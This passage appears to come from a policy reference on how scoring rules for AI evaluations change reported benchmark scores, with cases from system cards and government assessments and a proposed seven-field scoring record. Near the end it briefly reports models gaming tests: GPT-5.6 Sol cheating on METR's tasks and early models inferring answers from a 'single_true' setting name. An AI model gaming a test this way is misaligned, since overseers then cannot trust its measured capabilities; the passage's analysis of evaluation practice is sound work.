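| Correct if at least three attempts succeed | 16 |

All three scores come from the same replies. The second rule, pass@5, suits a task where someone can try repeatedly and recognise a success, but it would exaggerate the model's usefulness to someone who gets only one answer.

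The suggested system for numbering versions of an evaluation is less helpful for scoring. The first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix. The Taiwanese leaderboard's developers were fixing a bug when they removed an unintended fallback from their extraction rule, so version 1.0.0 would have become 1.0.1. Yet the fix changed 185 of 215 scores. Readers who assume a change to the third number is minor could miss one that reorders a leaderboard.

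The network recommends comparing early results with the developer's own and investigating large discrepancies. This is mainly meant to detect a badly hosted model, but the comparison can also expose a broken scorer, as it did on MATH-Hard. However, an evaluator might keep changing settings until the two numbers match and then present the result as independent confirmation. The network's advice to document every change and its effect would help readers spot this.

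Some of the tests that matter most to officials are outside the guide's scope. It excludes refusal tests, uplift studies and most of the extra questions raised by AI agents. It does mention searching transcripts for refusal phrases to find faults in an ordinary test. It asks evaluators to validate model-based searches against human labels, but doesn't ask the same for keyword searches, which missed most of Mistral 7B's refusals on XSTest.

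### Canada's list of things to disclose

The Canadian government's advice deals more directly with what evaluators should tell readers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), is part of a series by members of the network. The post is advisory and covers developers, government agencies and independent researchers.

ISED asks evaluators to specify how they calculate a metric, for example by giving "the mathematical equation or code for computing it". Evaluators should give the version and prompt of any model that scores the replies, and the instructions given to any human scorers. ISED also asks how extensively humans audited the automated scores and why the evaluator chose the scoring method.

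By this standard, the network's own ten-language exercise fell short, because its report doesn't name the judge.

Letting evaluators share either an equation or code leaves a large gap, because an equation can omit steps that affect the score. DROP's scorer used the standard F1 equation, but its fault was in the code that prepared the text, so nobody could have found it from the equation. For a multiple-choice test, the equation may be just correct answers divided by total answers. An evaluator who can share only one of the two should share the code.

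Evaluators also need to say more about human auditing than that it took place. ISED warns that a model judge can consistently overcount or undercount refusals, and recommends spot checks. A useful report would also give the judge's error rate for each model.

ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers isn't clearly better. The interval estimates how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions.

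A 95% confidence interval doesn't account for how the score would change under a different scorer. The Taiwanese model TAIDE scored 16.5% on 22,021 exam questions when only boxed answers counted, and 47.9% when answers were scored by pattern matching. The usual 95% interval around the first figure extends only about half a point each way, so a reader could think the score was very certain. With a test this large, the choice of scorer can affect the score far more than the luck of which questions were drawn.

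ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more and points to one from the US centre. It wants templates to stay flexible, since rigid ones can encourage gaming or discourage new methods. That concern is fair for a template that prescribes one way to score, but requiring evaluators to describe whatever scoring rule they used limits them much less.

### Details that evaluators may withhold

ISED favours as much transparency as possible but accepts three reasons for withholding material. A dataset may contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. Details of how testers got round a model's safeguards could help someone else do the same. Published questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability being tested.

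How much an evaluator shares can depend on the audience. The public might get a general description, while trusted government bodies get more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. For sensitive datasets, ISED suggests publishing how the evaluator built and validated them, perhaps with invented examples.

Some scoring details belong in the restricted version too. For misuse tests, ISED tells evaluators to withhold any feature of the metrics or protocol that would help an attacker. A rubric that awards marks for each correct step in making a toxin is a set of instructions for making it. A keyword scorer can also reveal the answers, since its list contains the words that a correct reply should include.

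Few scoring details are dangerous. An evaluator can keep a dangerous rubric secret and still publish the judge's name and version, its agreement with human experts, the method for combining marks and the number of unreadable replies. Fear of contamination is a reason to hide the answer to a question, but rarely the rule that extracts a letter from a reply. An evaluator who withholds details for safety reasons should therefore say which parts are missing and who has seen them.

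If a rubric has to stay secret, the evaluator can publish a hash of its text. A trusted reviewer who sees the rubric later can then confirm that the text hasn't changed.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers a field where these problems are common. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It includes a three-page template for AI developers and helps outsiders judge whether a published model report has enough detail to assess the tests. STREAM is not a government rule, so its influence depends on whether outsiders are willing to grade developers' reports and whether developers care about the grades.

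### What the EU can demand

The EU has stronger powers, but the information mainly goes to the regulator. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must document their evaluations, including the criteria and metrics, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. However, "metrics" could mean just the name of a measure, such as "accuracy", or a full account of how the developer calculated it.

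The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. According to the network's guide, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test, and external validity means that it holds in real conditions.

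In practice, nobody can reproduce an evaluation without its scorer, as Primus-Merged's conflicting scores on RedSage-Bench showed. A developer that kept no record of its scorer would struggle to show that its result was reproducible.

Reproducibility does not, however, require the developer to publish the scorer. A developer that gave the code to the AI Office, or let an outside assessor run it in confidence, would have a good argument that it had met the requirement. This would protect sensitive tests, but researchers and the public still wouldn't know how the reported percentage was calculated.

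Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include scoring code, judge prompts or stored replies. It can also run its own evaluation of a model, which would produce a second score, but officials would still need the developer's scorer to find the cause of any difference between the two scores.

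The Commission therefore has the clearest power to obtain a scorer, and ISED gives the clearest description of what to ask for. Neither ISED's post nor the network's guide asks evaluators to state how they count unreadable replies. Depending on that rule, Gemma-4's two correct answers could give it a score of 100.0% or 0.2%.

| Document | Status | Scoring details requested | Who would see them |
|---|---|---|---|
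| NIST AI 800-2 | Advisory draft | Protocol settings; possibly marks for each question and transcripts | Readers of the report |
| The network's guide | Agreed by members, advisory for evaluators | Scoring configuration, code version, judge logs, human validation, method of combining attempts | Mainly the evaluator, who keeps the records |
| ISED's post | Advisory | Equation or code, judge's version and prompt, instructions to human markers, extent of human auditing | The public, except for sensitive details |
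| STREAM | Advisory, not from a government | Enough detail to assess how rigorous the test was | Readers of a developer's model report |
| EU code of practice | Agreed by companies that sign | Evidence that results are reproducible | Mainly the AI Office |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluation criteria and metrics, plus further information needed to assess compliance | The AI Office or Commission, on request |

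## The smallest scoring record a policy decision needs

An official who has to act on a test result rarely has time to read the evaluator's code, and the existing reporting lists are long. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria in six categories, and the cards that the cybersecurity auditors recommend have nine headings for every task. Those lists cover the whole evaluation, but seven fields are enough to record how the evaluator scored the answers. The record below is this reference's own proposal, and no government or company has adopted it.

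### Testing the candidate fields

Eight fields are obvious candidates for the record: the type of scorer, the version of its code, the extraction rule, the credit rule, the denominator rule with the share of unreadable answers, the judge's model and prompt, the scorer's agreement with people, and stored outputs that someone else can re-score. A field belongs in the minimum record only if leaving it out would have hidden a known disagreement between scores, even with all the other fields filled in.

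| Candidate | Known disagreement | Would the other fields have shown it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scorer | Gemma-4 on RedSage-Bench: 45.7% or 86.6% | Yes, a full extraction rule would | Merge |
| Extraction rule | Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench: 0.3% or 80.0% | No, the same code produces both | Keep |
| Code version | Taiwanese leaderboard: a repair changed 185 of 215 scores | No, the stated rule stayed the same | Keep |
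| Credit rule | Llama-3.3 naming attackers: 44% or 70% | No | Keep |
| Denominator rule and counts | Gemma-4 classifying weaknesses: 100.0% or 0.2% | No | Keep |
| Judge's model and prompt | Essay judges: new versions moved average severity by up to 133 points in 1,000 | No, an old agreement figure would still look fine | Keep |
| Agreement with people | Refusals in Japanese: 17% by the judge, 38% by people | No, the judge's name doesn't show what it misses | Keep |
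| Stored outputs | DROP: correct answers scored zero | No, staff had to read the replies | Keep |

The smallest record omits only the separate field for scorer type, which is a weak label anyway. LLaMA-65B's 63.6% and 48.8% on MMLU both came from log-probability scoring, so that label would have made them look comparable. A full extraction rule would have specified whether the scorer compared letters or whole answers.

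The record needs the written rules and the number of refusals as well as the code. An expert could read most of the rules from the code, but most officials can't, and companies often keep their code private. The code also doesn't contain the number of refusals. A written rule can be wrong too, as the Taiwanese leaderboard's stated rule was about what its code did. A reviewer who has both can check one against the other.

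This test is biased towards faults that people have already found, usually because they had the outputs or the code. Undiscovered faults might require other fields. The record also leaves out the prompt, the token limit and the model's tools, which can change a score more than the scorer does. An official also needs these details, in a separate record of the run.

### A rule that acts at 50%

Suppose a government requires a security review before the release of any open model that scores at least 50% on RedSage-Bench. Gemma-4 scores 45.7% when pattern matching is used to extract the answer letter from its written responses and 86.6% when scored by log-probability, so whether it needs a review depends on the scoring method. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because Berriche and colleagues scored 30,000 questions, which gives a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either way.

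An official who saw only the 45.7% would probably approve the model. With the record, the official could see that the low score depends on one way of reading written answers and doesn't establish that the model is below the threshold. Averaging the two scores to get 66% would be a mistake because they measure different things.

The counts help as well. If $c$ replies are correct, $u$ are unreadable and $n$ is the number of questions, then the score after someone reads every unreadable reply must lie between

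$$\frac{c}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c+u}{n}$$

as long as the scorer marked the readable replies correctly. Starting from 45.7%, unreadable replies can't lift the model to 50% if they make up less than 4.3% of the total. If they make up more, the question stays open until someone re-scores the stored outputs.

A rule that requires "50% on RedSage-Bench" should also name the scorer. Otherwise, whoever runs the test chooses which score counts, and the scoring record can't show which one lawmakers intended. For a safety review, it seems sensible to act on the higher score, though an agency buying software that must return a readable answer letter might prefer the lower one. The record also can't show that 50% is the right threshold, or that a model that passes a security quiz can break into computer systems.

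The credit rule creates the same problem on tests that are closer to real attacks. In a joint assessment, the British and American government institutes ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, or 53% of the way, but finished the attack in only one of ten attempts. A 50% rule would apply to the average progress but not to the completion rate. Even the 53% is hard to interpret, because later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

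### A developer's result: GPT-6 Astra on tacit knowledge

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat. The test has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. The threshold is 80%, the score that experts get if their most common response to each question counts as their answer.

Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as successes. Those percentages imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and six wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran separate biology tests on Astra, leaves refusals out of the total, which would give a third score here.

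| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score (%) | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 38/60 | 63.3 | Below |
| Leave out | 38/44 | 86.4 | Above |
| Count as right | 54/60 | 90.0 | Above |

OpenAI publishes the lowest and highest of these scores and bases its decision on the highest, as a cautious upper bound. This is good practice. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests of this kind, and this test is the only one of the four where the treatment of refusals changes the outcome. OpenAI put Astra in its "High" risk category for biology and chemistry.

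The upper bound rises when a model refuses more questions, so a model that refused all 60 would score 100%. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 65% on this test without the adjustment and 83.8% with it. Astra therefore scores slightly lower than GPT-5.4 without the adjustment and six points higher with it. An official tracking the adjusted score could mistake more refusals for greater knowledge.

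The adjustment also depends on detecting refusals correctly. OpenAI detects them with what it calls probes and gives no error rate for these. If seven of the 16 apparent refusals were wrong answers, the adjusted score would be 78.3%, below the threshold.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, came even closer to the 80% threshold. In an appendix added to the card later in September, OpenAI reports its score as 79.2%. That isn't a whole number of questions, since 47 correct answers out of 60 is 78.3% and 48 is 80.0%. OpenAI labels the metric "cons@32", which normally means taking the most common of 32 answers. Half marks for ties could produce 79.2%, and so could averaging several runs or dropping some questions. OpenAI doesn't explain the figure in the appendix or state whether refusals count. It put Sol in the High category anyway, but under a binding 80% rule, a difference of half a question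 would have determined the model's category.

### A government result: GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), published by CAISI, the American centre then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes a test called ExploitBench. The test uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and a program checks for 16 capabilities, or flags, ranging from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags.

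| Field | OpenAI: Astra, tacit knowledge | CAISI: GLM-5.2, ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule | Partly: four options, but no rule for finding the chosen one | Mostly: a program checks 16 flags |
| Code version | Not given | Partly: CAISI's own version, built in Inspect, with no version number |
| Credit rule | Partly: the appendix names a consensus of 32 answers for sister models | Partly: share of flags captured, but no rule for combining attempts |
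| Denominator rule and counts | Mostly: 60 questions and two treatments of refusals, but nothing on unreadable replies | Partly: 41 flaws, but nothing on failed runs |
| Judge's model and prompt | No details of the probes that detect refusals | Not applicable |
| Agreement with people | Not given | Not given, though less important for a mechanical check |
| Stored outputs | No statement about re-scoring | No statement about re-scoring |

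Neither result has anything close to a complete scoring record, though a few more sentences would fill most of the gaps. The missing details matter in CAISI's case because the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published about two weeks later, gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%. That differs from CAISI's earlier figure by nearly three times the margin of error CAISI gave. UK AISI and CAISI don't explain the difference. They may have run the model again or changed how they combined attempts, and including a code version and a credit rule with each score would narrow down the possible causes.

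CAISI discloses more about other parts of its work. It marks one score in its results table as an estimate from a subset of the questions. It also says that it used Z.ai's own prompt for the maths tests, and that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Its description of SWE-Bench Verified is less clear. It reports the percentage of relevant test cases that the repaired code passed, which sounds like partial credit, but a repair usually counts only if it passes every test.

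The biggest gap is in the safety results. CAISI used "model graders" to decide how often GLM-5.2 fully complied with malicious or sensitive requests, and counted relevant keywords to measure how detailed each reply was. The report doesn't identify the graders, include their prompts, or show how often they agreed with people. The cyber part has only 30 requests, so one wrong verdict changes the compliance rate by 3.3 points. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than American models do also depends on these graders, so outsiders can't check it, though it may well be right.

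### When a developer changes the grader

OpenAI changed two of its cybersecurity scorers between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. One was for SEC-Bench Pro, where a model has to find flaws in browser software and prove that each is real. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader, which runs the model's proof on several versions of the software and has a language model classify the outcome. The company later decided this grader couldn't reliably tell whether a crash came from the intended flaw, which limited how high scores could go. For Astra, OpenAI added an agent that reads the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant files makes the proof fail.

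On this test, OpenAI gives 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the previous models. It doesn't say whether it re-scored Sol's old outputs with the new grader, ran Sol again or kept an old result. A general note warns that comparison scores may come from later versions of the older models. If the 79.1% came from the old grader, some of the 6.3-point improvement could be due to the new grader. Readers who see the scores elsewhere get even less information. For example, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists both in a table with no note about the grader.

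The other change was to the credit rule for ExploitBench. OpenAI originally pooled the flags a model captured over five attempts at each flaw and divided the count by 16. Under the new rule, a model that runs arbitrary code in any attempt gets credit for all 16. OpenAI discloses the change and says that it and new infrastructure raise scores slightly, but the text gives no model's score under both rules.

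The size of the effect depends on the model. Suppose a model runs arbitrary code on 20 of the 41 flaws, the average UK AISI / CAISI found for the most capable models. If it had captured 15 flags on each of those 20 flaws, the new rule would add three points to its score. If it had captured 12 on each, the rule would add 12 points. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, so its score would stay at 32%. A change like this widens the gap between the strongest models and the rest even if no model's attacks have improved.

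OpenAI handled another update better. On September 22, it released new versions of five alignment tests, including one that checks whether a model tries to get around a warning. It retested Astra on the new versions and published those scores alongside the other models' results, so readers can compare the models knowing which version was used for each.

Public corrections need the same care. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the launch announcement to show that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate. That explanation doesn't specify whether the scorer, the model or the run had changed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card didn't even give the number of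 questions in this test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

### When two scores can be compared

The proposed rule is to compare two scores only if the same scorer produced both, or if someone has re-scored both sets of outputs with one scorer. Otherwise, an official should report the scores separately and draw no conclusion from the difference. "The same scorer" means the same code version, rules and judge, not just the same benchmark name.

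| Scores | What the evaluators disclose | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (32%) and GLM-5.2 (24%), ExploitBench | One joint assessment, presented as one comparison | Compare, after confirming the scorer |
| GLM-5.2 in CAISI's report (21.4%) and in the joint assessment (24%), ExploitBench | No explanation of the difference | No comparison yet |
| Astra (85.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (79.1%), SEC-Bench Pro | A new grader, with nothing on whether it marked Sol's outputs | Ask OpenAI, or re-score |
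| Astra (100%) and GLM-5.2 (21.4%), ExploitBench | Different evaluators, and only OpenAI states that running arbitrary code earns full credit | Re-score from the stored flags |
| Astra (90.0%) and GPT-5.4 (65%), tacit knowledge | Only Astra's score counts refusals as successes | No comparison; use 90.0% and 83.8% |

The last mismatch occurred in a chart in the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI plotted GPT-5.4's unadjusted 65% beside adjusted scores for newer models. OpenAI explained in the text why the 65% looked so low. The unadjusted and adjusted scores fall on opposite sides of the 80% threshold, so someone who copied the chart without the text would have got the wrong answer.

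No plausible credit rule would close the 78.6-point gap between Astra and GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. An official can fairly conclude that Astra is far ahead, particularly since it also leads on other tests. This rule allows that conclusion and only prevents people from treating the 78.6 points as a measurement.

Re-scoring also can't correct for different conditions during the run. On ExploitGym, another test of turning software flaws into attacks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to two or six hours per task. For Astra, it replaced the time limit with a token cap and kept the test environment offline throughout. A fair comparison needs new runs of the older model.

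### Cost and gaming

Most of the record takes very little effort to produce, because a harness could print it with the score, as SacreBLEU prints its signature. Storing the replies takes little space too. At 2,000 characters each, the answers to all 30,000 RedSage-Bench questions take up about 60 megabytes. Agent tests produce much more text, but ten attempts at the simulated network attack, each limited to 100 million tokens, would still take up only roughly four gigabytes.

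Human checking takes the most work. At two minutes a reply, checking 100 replies takes more than three hours for each model, and a biological test may need a virologist to do it. That is a good reason to check fewer replies on a routine test, but it doesn't justify leaving the judge unchecked when a government is about to use its scores to restrict or clear a model.

Gaming is harder to deal with because the record shows which scorer a developer used but not which ones it discarded. A developer could try five scorers, publish the most favorable result and still fill in every field honestly. A rule that names the scorer in advance removes most of that freedom, and a regulator can apply its own scorer if the outputs are stored.

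Publishing more than one score also helps. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 sometimes fell back on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, during independent tests. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis published only blended scores, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. The denominator field therefore has to cover answers from a different model, as well as refusals and unreadable replies.

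Models can also cheat on tests. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete by itself, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. According to OpenAI, METR found so much cheating that it didn't consider the estimate robust. A credit rule for agents should state how to score a task that the model completed by exploiting a fault in the test.

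### Faults that a complete record would miss

An evaluator can fill in all seven fields for a bad test. OpenAI retired a test in which a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. The instructions didn't say how many of them did, but some early versions of its models worked out that only one did from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". Even if the scorer had marked every answer correctly, the result would have been misleading.

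ExploitBench had a similar problem. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given. It then used a different published flaw from memory and got full control. The flags were genuine, but OpenAI suspects that the model's familiarity with old flaws inflated its 100% score. The same card reports a score of 31.5% on a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends.

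Sometimes the most important setting is outside the scoring process, so very different results could have identical scoring records. Forlini reports that the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that even a reliable benchmark may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. A "fully documented" badge would hide that limit, so the record should show its entries and have no overall grade.

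### A public summary and a confidential record

OpenAI can keep its tacit knowledge questions secret and still disclose most of how it scored them. When publishing a test's content would be dangerous, the evaluator can split each field of the scoring record into a public part and a confidential part.

| Field | Public summary | Confidential record |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule | What the scorer looks for, in a sentence | The exact pattern or procedure |
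| Code version | Version number or hash | The code |
| Credit rule | How partial marks and repeated attempts combine | The full marking guide |
| Denominator rule and counts | Numbers right, wrong, refused, unreadable and failed | The mark for each question |
| Judge's model and prompt | Name, version and a hash of the prompt | The prompt |
| Agreement with people | Agreement and sample size for each model | The human labels |
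| Stored outputs | Who holds them and who may re-score them | The outputs |

There are precedents for publishing some details and restricting others. OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards and keeps a fuller internal report with details that could help attackers. Several developers also share details of their evaluations with government institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Berriche and colleagues' software exports total scores and settings to the Every Eval Ever database but withholds the questions.

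The public counts fit on one line, so they can travel with the score. For Astra's tacit knowledge result, the line would begin like this:

`questions:60|right:38|wrong:6|refused:16|unreadable:not recorded|code:not recorded`

This record reveals nothing about biology, but a reader could still use it to work out all three scores, see that the threshold falls between them, and know which two details to ask OpenAI for.

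The confidential record is useful only if someone outside the company examines it. A government institute could re-score a random sample of the stored outputs and publish how often its scores matched the developer's. If the evaluator refuses access, the public summary should state that nobody else has checked the score.
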